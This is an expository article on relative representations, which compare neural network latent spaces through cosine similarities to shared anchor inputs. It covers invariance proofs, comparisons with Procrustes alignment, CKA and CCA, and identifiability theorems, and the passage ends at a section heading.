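# Relative representations: comparing neural networks through shared anchor points

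## Comparing two networks through shared reference inputs

A relative representation describes an input to a neural network by listing how similar the network's internal representation of that input is to its representations of a fixed set of other inputs. Researchers use these lists to compare networks whose internal coordinates are unrelated, and to join part of one network to part of another. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues named the method in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (2022), which they presented in 2023 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

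A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer produces a list of numbers, and the list at a chosen layer is the input's embedding. An embedding of $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, called the network's latent space at that layer. Everything before the chosen layer is the encoder and everything after it is the decoder, whether the decoder rebuilds an image or only picks a label. In a network that does its task well, inputs that are similar for the task tend to have embeddings that lie close together, so the embedding of a cat photograph tends to be nearer to those of other cats than to those of cars.

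### Why retraining changes the coordinates

Training starts from random weights and runs through the data in random order. Two runs of the same architecture on the same data usually end with about the same accuracy and with quite different numbers for the same image. The reason is that the training objective scores only the output, and many sets of coordinates lead to the same output. Suppose the decoder begins by multiplying the embedding $e$ by a matrix $W$. Rotate every embedding with an orthogonal matrix $Q$ and replace $W$ by $WQ^\top$. Since $WQ^\top Qe = We$, the output stays the same for every input. Each solution therefore has infinitely many equally good twins, and the random start has a large say in which one training reaches. (Real layers narrow this freedom somewhat. A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately treats the axes as special. So the argument explains why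 coordinates can differ, and doesn't prove that trained networks differ only by rotations.)

Moschella and colleagues illustrate this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. They trained one on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and limited the code to two numbers so that a scatter plot could show the whole latent space without projection. They then retrained it from scratch several times. The digits landed in different places each time, but the distances between points stayed about the same, so each plot is roughly a rotated or flipped copy of the others.

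They repeated the exercise with a code that had too many dimensions to plot directly, so they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which points spread most. When they fitted PCA separately to each run, the plots looked much the same, but when they fitted it to the first run and applied it to the others, the plots did not line up. These results are suggestive, but they rest on visual comparison of autoencoders trained on one easy dataset, and the PCA plots show only the directions of greatest spread.

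### Fitting a map, or comparing relations

One way to compare two such spaces is to fit a map between them, usually a linear one. Both networks embed the same $n$ inputs, and their embeddings form the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. The map should send each row of $X$ close to the matching row of $Y$. Procrustes alignment allows only rotations and reflections, so it finds the orthogonal matrix $R$ that minimises $\lVert XR - Y\rVert_F$, the square root of the summed squared errors. This problem has a closed-form solution. The map converts the first network's embeddings to the second network's coordinates, so the second network's decoder can use them without being changed.

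The alternative leaves both spaces unchanged and compares relations inside each. If both networks place an image of a 4 nearer to a certain 9 than to a certain 0, they agree on that relation whatever their axes are. Moschella (2024), in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, calls learning a map between spaces "direct translation" and comparing relations "universal representation". Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, describes the tradeoff between them. Direct translation needs a separate map for each pair of networks, so ten networks need 45 maps. Universal representation needs only one conversion per network, ten in all, but the converted embeddings are no longer in any network's native coordinates, so an existing decoder can't use them.

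Relational comparison is much older than the 2022 paper. In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), and again in a fuller article in 2000, Laakso and Cottrell took up a question from the philosophy of mind. They asked how two people can have the same thought if a thought is a pattern of activity in a network and no two people's networks are wired the same way. They proposed measuring the distances between activation patterns within each network, then comparing those distances across networks. They tried this on artificial networks that had learned the same categorisation task, and found similar internal representations even when the networks had different numbers of hidden units and received their inputs in different encodings.

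Neuroscientists met the same obstacle when they tried to test computer models of the brain against recordings. They couldn't tell which unit of the model corresponded to which recorded cell, or to which voxel (a small block of tissue) in a brain scan. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) got around this by tabulating how different each system's responses were to every pair of stimuli, and then comparing the tables. Moschella and colleagues also cite a 2012 article by Raizada and Connolly on decoding across people, which means working out what one person is seeing or doing from patterns learned on other people's scans. According to the article's title, "neural similarity space" solves the problem.

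Olah's blog post *Visualizing Representations* (2015) brought the distance table to deep learning. Olah flattened each network's table into one long vector and laid the vectors out on a plane, so that each point represented a whole network. In a footnote, Moschella and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, Olah was the first to acknowledge that retrained networks end up nearly the same up to an isometry, a transformation that preserves distances. This credit makes sense only if read narrowly, given what Laakso and Cottrell had already reported by 2000.

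The 2022 paper added explicit coordinates. A relative representation is a vector for one particular image that a module from another network could take as its input. Comparing two distance tables doesn't yield such a vector, only a result for the two systems as a whole, such as a correlation or a position on a map.

### The definition and the procedure

Write $E$ for the encoder and $e_x = E(x)$ for the embedding of an input $x$, also called its absolute representation. Choose $k$ inputs $a_1, \dots, a_k$ as anchors. The relative representation of $x$ is

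$$r_x = \big(\mathrm{sim}(e_x, e_{a_1}),\ \mathrm{sim}(e_x, e_{a_2}),\ \dots,\ \mathrm{sim}(e_x, e_{a_k})\big).$$

Any similarity function can stand in for $\mathrm{sim}$. Moschella and colleagues use cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

the cosine of the angle between two vectors as seen from the origin. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed, and their lengths drop out.

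Suppose a network embeds an input at $(3,4)$ and two anchors at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The relative representation of the input is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose a second network produces the same embeddings rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in size, so the input is at $(-8,6)$ and the anchors are at $(0,2)$ and $(-2,0)$. Every coordinate has changed, but the relative representation is still $(0.6, 0.8)$.

To compare networks A and B, one proceeds as follows.

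1. Choose $k$ anchors that both networks can process, or $k$ matched pairs of anchors, and fix their order.
2. Run the anchors through A's encoder and keep the embeddings. Do the same with B.
3. Run the inputs of interest through A's encoder, and compute the cosine of each embedding with each of A's anchor embeddings, in the fixed order.
4. Repeat step 3 in B, using only B's embeddings and B's anchors.
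5. Compare the two lists for each input directly, or pass A's lists to a decoder that learned its task on B's.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to one matrix multiplication per network, after scaling every embedding to length 1, and require no training. The lists from both networks have $k$ entries regardless of layer width, so a 384-dimensional space can be compared directly with a 768-dimensional one.

### The anchors are paired data

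Relative representations need paired data even though they involve no learned map. The $k$ anchors are $k$ pairs, because someone has to know that A's seventh anchor and B's seventh anchor are the same thing. If B's anchors were shuffled, the seventh number could measure closeness to a cat in one network and closeness to a lorry in the other, and the lists would no longer correspond. Moschella lists a known partial correspondence among the assumptions of the problem, and Maiorca derives both the relational methods and the fitted maps from the same set of pairs.

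Paired anchors are often easy to obtain. Two image classifiers can both process the same photographs, and the anchors need no labels. When the networks take different kinds of input, the researcher needs parallel anchors, which are items known to correspond across the two spaces. For review classifiers in English, Spanish, French and Japanese, Moschella and colleagues machine-translated English reviews. Separately, they drew 768 sentences that exist in all four languages from a corpus built from Wikipedia. These sentences have little to do with product reviews, but an anchor need not come from the network's training data as long as the encoder can embed it sensibly.

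Anyone with 300 anchor pairs could also use them to fit a Procrustes alignment. The relative method avoids the fitting step and the separate map for every pair of networks, but it still needs the anchor pairs.

### The assumption about angles

The method works to the extent that two trainings differ by something cosines ignore. Moschella and colleagues call this their core assumption. If changing the random seed (or the data order, or another such factor) turns each embedding $e$ into $Te$, then $T$ leaves the angle between any two embeddings unchanged:

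$$\angle(e_x, e_y) = \angle(Te_x, Te_y).$$

Rotations about the origin, reflections and uniform rescaling all satisfy this. Two other simple changes do not, as applying them to the input and both anchors in the small example above shows.

| Change to the second network's space | Relative representation of the input |
| --- | --- |
| None | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Turned by 90 degrees and doubled | (0.60, 0.80) |
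| Shifted by 5 along the first axis | (0.89, 0.96) |
| Stretched threefold along the first axis | (0.91, 0.41) |

The shift keeps every distance but can change angles measured from the origin. The assumption concerns those angles, so the autoencoder plots, which show distances being preserved from run to run, are not quite evidence for it. Moschella and colleagues respond that networks commonly contain normalisation layers that centre their embeddings. This is reasonable to expect of many architectures, but isn't guaranteed for a given layer. A learned linear map would undo the stretch perfectly, yet the relative representations differ, so a poor match between relative representations doesn't establish that two networks hold different information.

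Moschella later restated the assumption more carefully. He requires only the absolute size of the angle to be preserved, which explicitly allows mirror images, and he expects the relation to hold only approximately. He also limits the similarity to the part of the latent space that the data occupy. Inputs unlike the training data may fall outside that part, where there is no particular reason to expect the two networks to agree.

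The 2022 paper points to the implicit biases of optimisation to explain why angles might be preserved between networks. These biases push a network that generalises to give similar embeddings to inputs that are similar for the task. This makes it plausible that retrained networks resemble each other, but it doesn't show that angles in particular are preserved. Maiorca acknowledges that there is no theorem for determining which pairs of networks will have geometry similar enough for the method, so each pair has to be tested.

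### How researchers score a match

Stitching means feeding the output of one network's encoder, $E_A$, into another network's decoder, $D_B$, and measuring how well the combined model, $D_B \circ E_A$, does the task. Earlier work, starting with Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015, put a small trainable layer between the encoder and decoder. In zero-shot stitching, the two parts are joined without further training or adjustment.

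With relative representations, a researcher trains decoder $D_B$ on network B's relative representations, freezes it, and then gives it network A's. The stitched model computes $D_B(r^A_x)$, where $r^A_x$ is the relative representation of $x$ in network A. The stitching is "zero-shot" because joining the two parts requires no further training, although the decoder has already been trained for its task on relative representations. The stitched model's score depends on the task, such as classification accuracy or reconstruction error, and is most informative when compared with the score of the same decoder using its own encoder.

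Other scores don't use a decoder. They measure how well the relative representations of $n$ inputs match between the two networks.

Retrieval at 1 (R@1) is the share of inputs whose nearest neighbour in the other space is the same input. For each word in network A, one finds the closest relative representation among all $n$ words in network B and counts a success if it belongs to the same word. Random guessing has an expected R@1 of $1/n$, so a score of 0.5 is much more impressive with 20,000 candidates than with three.

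Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) gives partial credit when the correct match is ranked high but not first. Each input scores 1 divided by the rank of its correct match, and MRR is the average score. Three inputs with ranks 1, 2 and 4 score 1, 1/2 and 1/4, which gives an MRR of 0.58 and an R@1 of 0.33. On the same candidates, MRR is never below R@1. R@1 is at least $2 \times \mathrm{MRR} - 1$, because an input whose correct match is not first scores at most 1/2. An MRR of 0.9 therefore implies an R@1 of at least 0.8.

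Neighbourhood overlap tests whether an input keeps the same company in both spaces. Take its $k'$ nearest neighbours in each (ten, in the 2022 paper's experiment on word embeddings), giving sets $N_A$ and $N_B$, and compute the Jaccard similarity

$$J = \frac{|N_A \cap N_B|}{|N_A \cup N_B|}.$$

Two sets of ten neighbours that share five members score 5/15, or 0.33, even though half of each set is shared. The 2022 paper describes an average of such scores as the share of neighbourhoods that match exactly, but the formula computes average overlap, which is how Maiorca describes it.

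The formula in Moschella and colleagues' appendix uses A's vector for the input to look up neighbours in both spaces, so swapping A and B can change the score. The score would be the same in both directions if the formula used each network's own vector to look up neighbours in that network's space.

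## What the mathematics guarantees

R@1, MRR and neighbourhood overlap are all computed from lists of cosines, so they can only reflect information that the cosines preserve. Elementary algebra is enough to determine which changes to a latent space leave the cosines unchanged and what information is lost. It's harder to determine whether independently trained networks differ only by changes that preserve the cosines, and the relevant theorems require strong assumptions.

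### Rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling

Suppose the second network's embeddings are the first network's after the change $e \mapsto \alpha Qe$, where $\alpha$ is a nonzero number and $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, meaning $Q^\top Q = I$. Such a $Q$ is a rotation or a reflection, and it preserves lengths because $\lVert Qu\rVert^2 = u^\top Q^\top Qu = \lVert u\rVert^2$. For any two embeddings $u$ and $v$,

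$$\cos(\alpha Qu, \alpha Qv) = \frac{\alpha^2\, u^\top Q^\top Q v}{|\alpha|\lVert Qu\rVert\; |\alpha|\lVert Qv\rVert} = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert} = \cos(u,v).$$

When $u$ is the input and $v$ is each anchor in turn, every entry of the relative representation stays the same. García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024) state the invariance in this form in *Relative Representations*.

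The proof also works when $Q$ is not square, since a tall matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 satisfies $Q^\top Q = I$. So the result holds when a 768-dimensional space contains an exact copy of a 384-dimensional one. The factor $\alpha$ can also differ from one input to the next, as long as it is positive, because each vector's length cancels separately.

An invertible linear map preserves all cosines only if it is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix. Suppose $T$ preserves all cosines. Any two distinct standard basis vectors $b_i$ and $b_j$ are perpendicular, so $Tb_i$ and $Tb_j$ must be too. The vectors $b_i + b_j$ and $b_i - b_j$ are also perpendicular, and their images are perpendicular only if $Tb_i$ and $Tb_j$ have equal length. The columns of $T$ are therefore perpendicular and equally long, so $T$ is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix.

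### Shifts and stretches

The earlier example had an input at $(3,4)$, anchors at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the list $(0.6, 0.8)$. Take its rotated and doubled copy, with the input at $(-8,6)$ and the anchors at $(0,2)$ and $(-2,0)$, and add $(10,0)$ to every point. The input lands at $(2,6)$ and the anchors at $(10,2)$ and $(8,0)$, so the cosines become

$$\frac{2\cdot 10 + 6\cdot 2}{\sqrt{40}\,\sqrt{104}} \approx 0.50, \qquad \frac{2\cdot 8}{\sqrt{40}\cdot 8} \approx 0.32.$$

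The input used to be closer in angle to the second anchor and is now closer to the first, so the order of the two similarities has reversed.

A stretch can do the same. Stretching the first axis of the original example tenfold moves the input to $(30,4)$ and the anchors to $(10,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so the cosine similarities become about $(0.99, 0.13)$.

Subtracting each network's mean anchor embedding from its embeddings before taking cosines removes the effect of the shift with little computation. In the example, this gives about $(-0.16, 0.16)$ both before and after the shift. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, add a centring step because their method involves no training that could compensate for an offset. Centring on the anchor mean loses one dimension, since the $k$ centred anchors sum to zero and so supply at most $k-1$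 independent directions. In the example, this makes the two coordinates the same number with opposite signs. Removing an unknown stretch requires a different similarity function, such as a cosine computed after whitening.

### What the lists leave out

Because cosines don't depend on length, inputs with embeddings $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$ have the same relative representation. Maiorca and colleagues argue that a classifier ending in a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, doesn't need length. Multiplying an embedding $x$ by $\alpha$ changes a linear layer's output from $Wx + b$ to $\alpha Wx + b$, and they treat this as a change in the softmax's temperature, which changes the classifier's confidence but not its top label. This is exact only if the bias $b$ is zero. With a nonzero bias and a small enough $\alpha$, the bias alone determines the label. The argument also doesn't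 apply to a decoder that reconstructs an image, because its output has no top label.

There can also be too few anchors to tell embeddings apart. Let $\mathbf{A}$ be the matrix whose $k$ rows are network A's anchor embeddings, scaled to length 1, and let $x$ be an input's embedding, also scaled to length 1. The relative representation is then $r_x = \mathbf{A}x$. In three dimensions, with anchors on the first two axes, the points $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$ both have the relative representation $(0.6, 0)$, although the angle between them is about 106 degrees.

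In general, the list determines the part of $x$ that lies in the span of the anchors. Because $x$ has length 1, the list also determines the length of the remaining part, but not its direction. If only one dimension is missing from the span, as in the example, only the sign of the remaining part is unknown. With 300 anchors in a 768-dimensional space, at least 468 dimensions are missing. How much this matters depends on where the embeddings are, since nothing is lost if they all lie within the span.

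If the anchors do span the whole space, one can recover the direction exactly:

$$x = \mathbf{A}^+ r_x, \qquad \mathbf{A}^+ = (\mathbf{A}^\top \mathbf{A})^{-1}\mathbf{A}^\top.$$

$\mathbf{A}^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $\mathbf{A}$. An existing decoder can't decode relative representations, so Maiorca and colleagues use the pseudoinverse to convert them into coordinates it can decode. They compute an input's list with network A's anchors, then multiply it by the pseudoinverse of network B's anchor matrix $\mathbf{B}$. The result, $\mathbf{B}^+\mathbf{A}x$, is in B's native coordinates. The original length is still lost, so they restore a typical scale from the statistics of B's anchors.

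This inversion amplifies errors when anchors are nearly parallel. With anchors at $(1,0)$ and $(0.995, 0.1)$, recovering the second coordinate of $x$ requires dividing $r_2 - 0.995\,r_1$ by 0.1, so an error of 0.01 in $r_2$ becomes an error of 0.1 in that coordinate. In practice, anchors tend to resemble one another because data fill only part of the latent space. Maiorca and colleagues therefore drop anchors that are too close in angle to those already chosen, repeat the selection from several random starts, and average the reconstructions.

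### The map that the anchors define

The relative method involves no fitted map, but it does involve a map. The following derivation uses only the definitions and comes from no published source. Let $x$ be a unit-length embedding in network A and $y$ one in network B, and let row $i$ of $\mathbf{A}$ and row $i$ of $\mathbf{B}$ belong to the same anchor pair. The dot product of the two relative representations is

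$$r_x^\top r_y = (\mathbf{A}x)^\top(\mathbf{B}y) = x^\top(\mathbf{A}^\top\mathbf{B})\,y.$$

The matrix in the middle, $\mathbf{A}^\top\mathbf{B} = \sum_i a_i b_i^\top$, is a linear map between the two spaces, with one term in the sum for each anchor pair. It requires no optimisation, but it depends on the choice of anchor pairs.

Its singular value decomposition shows how it relates to Procrustes alignment. Write $\mathbf{A}^\top\mathbf{B} = USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular unit columns and $S$ is diagonal with entries $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. Procrustes alignment on the same anchors looks for the orthogonal $R$ that minimises

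$$\lVert \mathbf{A}R - \mathbf{B}\rVert_F^2 = \lVert\mathbf{A}\rVert_F^2 + \lVert\mathbf{B}\rVert_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top\mathbf{A}^\top\mathbf{B}).$$

The first two terms don't depend on $R$, so the task is to maximise the trace, which equals $\sum_i s_i\,(U^\top RV)_{ii}$. None of those diagonal entries can exceed 1, and all of them reach 1 at $R = UV^\top$. (Maiorca lists equal dimensions among the requirements of Procrustes alignment. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, handle unequal ones with the same decomposition, by allowing a rectangular matrix with perpendicular unit columns.)

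So a comparison after Procrustes alignment uses $x^\top UV^\top y$, and a relative comparison uses $x^\top USV^\top y$. With $p = U^\top x$ and $q = V^\top y$, these are

$$\text{Procrustes: } \sum_i p_i q_i, \qquad\qquad \text{relative: } \sum_i s_i\, p_i q_i.$$

The only difference is the weights $s_i$. Each weight is a sum over the anchors,

$$s_i = \sum_j (a_j^\top u_i)(b_j^\top v_i),$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the $i$-th columns of $U$ and $V$. It is large when the anchors extend far along that pair of directions and the two networks place them consistently. The weights sum to at most $k$, and their sum divided by $k$ is the average cosine between paired anchors after Procrustes alignment.

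This weighting could help by reducing the influence of directions in which the anchors carry little signal. It could also hurt if the space is anisotropic, meaning that a few directions or a common offset dominate the embeddings. Suppose two networks agree perfectly and the average of their unit-length anchors has length 0.9 (this length would be near 0 if the anchors pointed evenly in all directions). Then a single direction gets at least 81% of the total weight.

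Researchers usually compare relative representations by cosine, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two lists:

$$\cos(r_x, r_y) = \frac{x^\top\mathbf{A}^\top\mathbf{B}\,y}{\sqrt{x^\top\mathbf{A}^\top\mathbf{A}\,x}\;\sqrt{y^\top\mathbf{B}^\top\mathbf{B}\,y}}.$$

With this normalisation, identical lists always score 1, but the directions still have unequal weights. For example, if two identical networks have anchors at $(0.96, 0.28)$ and $(0.96, -0.28)$, about 16 degrees on either side of the first axis, the weights are 1.84 for the first axis and 0.16 for the second. Two perpendicular inputs, $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$, then have the lists $(0.88, 0.48)$ and $(0.48, 0.88)$, whose cosine is 0.84.

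A high average cosine between relative representations can therefore come from the placement of the anchors, and it means little without the average for mismatched inputs. R@1 and MRR already make this comparison because they rank the correct match against the wrong ones. If the anchors spread evenly in all directions and the networks agree, the weights are all equal, and the relative cosine equals the cosine after Procrustes alignment.

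The pseudoinverse method also defines a map, $\mathbf{B}^+\mathbf{A}$. Maiorca describes the method as estimating no map, which is right in the sense that it doesn't search for the best one. But the map is correct only under the rotation assumption. Suppose an invertible linear map $T$ turns network A's space into network B's. The correct map is then $T$, but $\mathbf{B}^+\mathbf{A}$ equals $(T^{-1})^\top$, ignoring the rescaling of anchors to length 1. The two are equal only when $T$ is orthogonal. For example, if $T$ stretches the first axis tenfold, $\mathbf{B}^+\mathbf{A}$ compresses it tenfold. A general linear map fitted on the same anchors would recover $T$, provided the anchors span the space.

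### Columns of a similarity matrix

Relative representations are also a piece of something older. Let $\hat X$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows are the unit-length embeddings of all the inputs in one network. The similarity matrix $C = \hat X\hat X^\top$ then holds the cosine between every pair of inputs. If the anchors are the inputs with numbers in a set $J$, the relative representations of all $n$ inputs are

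$$\hat X\mathbf{A}^\top = C_{:,J},$$

which is the columns of $C$ that belong to the anchors. Each input's relative representation is its row of the similarity matrix with the other columns deleted. For 10,000 inputs the full matrix holds about 50 million distinct pairs, and 300 anchors keep 3 million entries.

Representational similarity analysis, the neuroscientists' method of comparing tables of differences, uses the whole matrix. With $D_{ij} = 1 - C_{ij}$ as the difference between inputs $i$ and $j$, one version of its score is

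$$\mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{corr}\big(\{D^A_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{D^B_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big),$$

the correlation between the two networks' differences across all pairs.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used similarity score for neural networks, is a close relative. Kornblith and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for this purpose. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' embeddings of the same $n$ inputs as rows, without rescaling to length 1. Following the notation in *RL's Razor* (2025), put $K = XX^\top$, $L = YY^\top$ and $H = I - \frac1n\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Multiplying by $H$ subtracts the mean embedding. With $\bar K = HKH$ and $\bar L = HLH$,

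$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle\bar K, \bar L\rangle_F}{\lVert\bar K\rVert_F\,\lVert\bar L\rVert_F},$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle_F$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. (Readers who want to implement CKA should beware of the formula in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), which squares the norms in the denominator. The score would then change whenever one network's embeddings doubled in size, contrary to the invariance that the same passage correctly describes.)

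To see the connection, skip the centring, scale every embedding to length 1, and use all $n$ inputs as anchors. $K$ and $L$ become the two cosine matrices, and the score becomes

$$\frac{\langle C^A, C^B\rangle_F}{\lVert C^A\rVert_F\,\lVert C^B\rVert_F} = \frac{\sum_x r^A_x\cdot r^B_x}{\sqrt{\sum_x\lVert r^A_x\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x\lVert r^B_x\rVert^2}}.$$

This is a cosine between the two networks' relative representations, pooled over all inputs. Choosing $k$ anchors amounts to computing it on a sample of the columns.

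The numerator of CKA equals $\lVert (HX)^\top HY\rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared singular values of the centred cross-product matrix. The error after Procrustes alignment on the same centred data depends on the plain sum of those values. Because CKA squares them, it gives even more weight than Procrustes does to the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Centring removes a common offset, but a few high-variance directions can still dominate the CKA score.

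Another family of scores is based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older technique that finds the most correlated pairs of directions in two datasets. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) note in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that CCA-based measures stay the same under any invertible linear map. The three approaches compare as follows.

| Change to one network's space | Relative representation (cosine) | CKA | CCA |
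| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation or reflection | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Uniform rescaling | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Different positive rescaling of each input | unchanged | can change | can change |
| Common shift | can change | unchanged | unchanged |
| Stretch along one axis | can change | can change | unchanged |

### Why training might not preserve angles

The algebra so far matters only if retrained networks differ by something close to a rotation. Some changes to a network's weights alter the angles but leave its output the same for every input. For example, many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network still computes the same function. But its hidden layer is stretched tenfold along one axis, which is the stretch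 that moved $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0.99, 0.13)$.

García-Castellanos and colleagues draw on earlier work that classifies such symmetries. For common activation functions, including ReLU, each symmetry reorders the axes and rescales each one. Reordering the axes preserves angles, but rescaling them unevenly generally doesn't. They prove that standardising each axis before taking cosines removes the rescaling and any shift, though the result is no longer exactly invariant to general rotations.

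Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied the same problem in regularised linear models, where they could solve for the embeddings exactly. Consider a recommender that predicts a rating as the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Doubling one coordinate in every item vector and halving the same coordinate in every user vector leaves every prediction unchanged, but it changes the cosines between items. Steck and colleagues found that the cosines aren't unique in some of their models, and that in others the regularisation implicitly controls them. The second result is partly encouraging for relative representations, because if the training recipe fixes the scaling, two runs of the same recipe may well agree on angles. Problems would then arise when the recipes differ.

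A reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), accepts that the problem is real but attributes it to a mismatch between the training objective and the later use of cosines. If training constrains embeddings to length 1, an axis can't be stretched without breaking the constraint. Cosine and Euclidean distance then also rank neighbours identically, since $1 - \cos(u,v) = \frac12\lVert u - v\rVert^2$ for unit vectors. The defence therefore works for encoders that normalise their embeddings during training, but not for a classifier's hidden layer, where cosines are used only after training.

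### Theorems for classifiers and language models

Identifiability theory asks how much freedom is left once a model's outputs are fixed. Nielsen and colleagues work with models that assign probabilities to labels $y$ by

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\!\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\!\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the input's embedding and $g(y)$ is a vector for each label. Ordinary classifiers fit this form, and so do language models that predict the next token. Suppose two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and label. Suppose also that the embeddings and label vectors are diverse, meaning that after subtracting a reference vector from each set they still span the whole $M$-dimensional space. Then an invertible matrix $T$ exists with $f(x) = Tf'(x)$ for every $x$. The diversity condition is easy to meet in a language model such as GPT-2, which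 has about 50,000 possible tokens and far fewer embedding dimensions.

The theorem guarantees that a linear map relates the two models' representations, but preserving angles requires a rotation. Two models could therefore behave identically and still have quite different relative representations. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends more generally that researchers prioritize quantities that such transformations can't change.

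There are two reasons not to use a similarity measure that ignores all invertible linear maps. First, if there are no more inputs than dimensions and the inputs' embeddings are linearly independent, some invertible linear map carries them onto any other such set, so every pair of networks would count as identical. Second, Kornblith and colleagues, as summarised by Nielsen and colleagues, argue that a measure should ignore only orthogonal changes, because the relative scales of activations matter for the task and gradient descent behaves the same way in a rotated space. Nielsen and colleagues regard the choice of measure as an open question. I think they're right, because output equivalence and similarity of the geometry relevant to training are different properties.

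The conclusion also depends on the strong assumption that the two models' outputs are exactly equal, and it can fail badly when they are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have output distributions that are arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence while no linear map relates their embeddings. Their construction gives all label vectors the same length $\rho$, permutes the label vectors in the second model, and moves each cluster of embeddings along with its label. As $\rho$ grows, both models become almost certain of the same label, and the probabilities of the other labels, where the models still disagree, shrink towards zero. In a simulation, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the embeddings stayed at or below 0.001.

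The effect was milder in trained networks. Two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. The truck cluster was between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in the other. The average canonical correlation was 0.55. These networks had only two embedding dimensions, which forces clusters into a ring and limits how consistent their neighbours can be, so the result may not hold at ordinary widths. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

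### Theorems for contrastive learning

The strongest support for the angle assumption comes from contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give similar embeddings to related views, such as two crops of one photograph, and dissimilar embeddings to unrelated items. Theorists suppose that hidden factors $z$ generate each observation and ask how the embedding relates to $z$. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, prove that the embedding equals $Qz$ for almost every $z$, with $Q$ orthogonal, under these conditions:

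- The factors lie uniformly on a unit sphere, and different factors always produce different observations.
- The factors of a related view follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere, centred on $z$. Its density is positive everywhere, so any factor can change.
- The encoder can represent any function and outputs vectors of length 1.
- Training reaches the global minimum of the loss, in the limit of infinitely many unrelated items for comparison.

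The result extends *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021), and the new proof doesn't require the map from factors to embeddings to be differentiable. If one network computes $Q_1z$ and another computes $Q_2z$, the orthogonal map $Q_2Q_1^\top$ takes the first space to the second, so all cosines agree, as do the relative representations built from them. The result therefore proves the core assumption of Moschella and colleagues under these conditions.

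The second condition rarely holds in practice, because most ways of producing a related view leave some factors alone. Recolouring a photograph of a dog doesn't turn it into a cat. Zaliaduonis and colleagues split the factors into a fixed part $u$ and a varying part $v$, and show that the map

$$h_\lambda(u,v) = \frac{(u,\lambda v)}{\lVert(u,\lambda v)\rVert},$$

with $\lambda$ slightly below 1, achieves a lower loss than any orthogonal map. Shrinking $v$ brings related views closer together, and for a small change the gain outweighs the cost of spreading embeddings less evenly over the sphere. This is an uneven stretch, so it changes cosines.

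Their synthetic experiments fit the prediction. They used a three-dimensional sphere of factors and five ways of generating observations, with five random seeds for each. $R^2$ measured how well the embedding recovered the true factors up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). When every factor could vary, a plain multilayer network scored at least 0.99 in all five cases. With one factor fixed, its score fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 in four cases and averaged 0.72 in the fifth, with large variation between seeds. Encoders designed to invert the generating process still scored at least 0.88 in the four cases where the researchers could build one.

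But these results compare an encoder with the true factors, whereas relative representations compare two encoders with each other. Two networks that distort the factors in the same way would still produce the same cosines. So if a condition fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but the networks' angles may still match.

Other contrastive theorems leave different transformations undetermined. *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations* (2023) derives conditions under which several losses recover the factors up to an affine map. This doesn't guarantee that cosines are preserved, because affine maps can include shifts and stretches. Zimmermann and colleagues also study losses built on certain non-Euclidean distances, which recover the factors up to permutations, sign flips and rescalings. Permutations and sign flips of the axes preserve cosines, and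 a rescaling does if it is the same on every axis.

### From matching cosines back to a rotation

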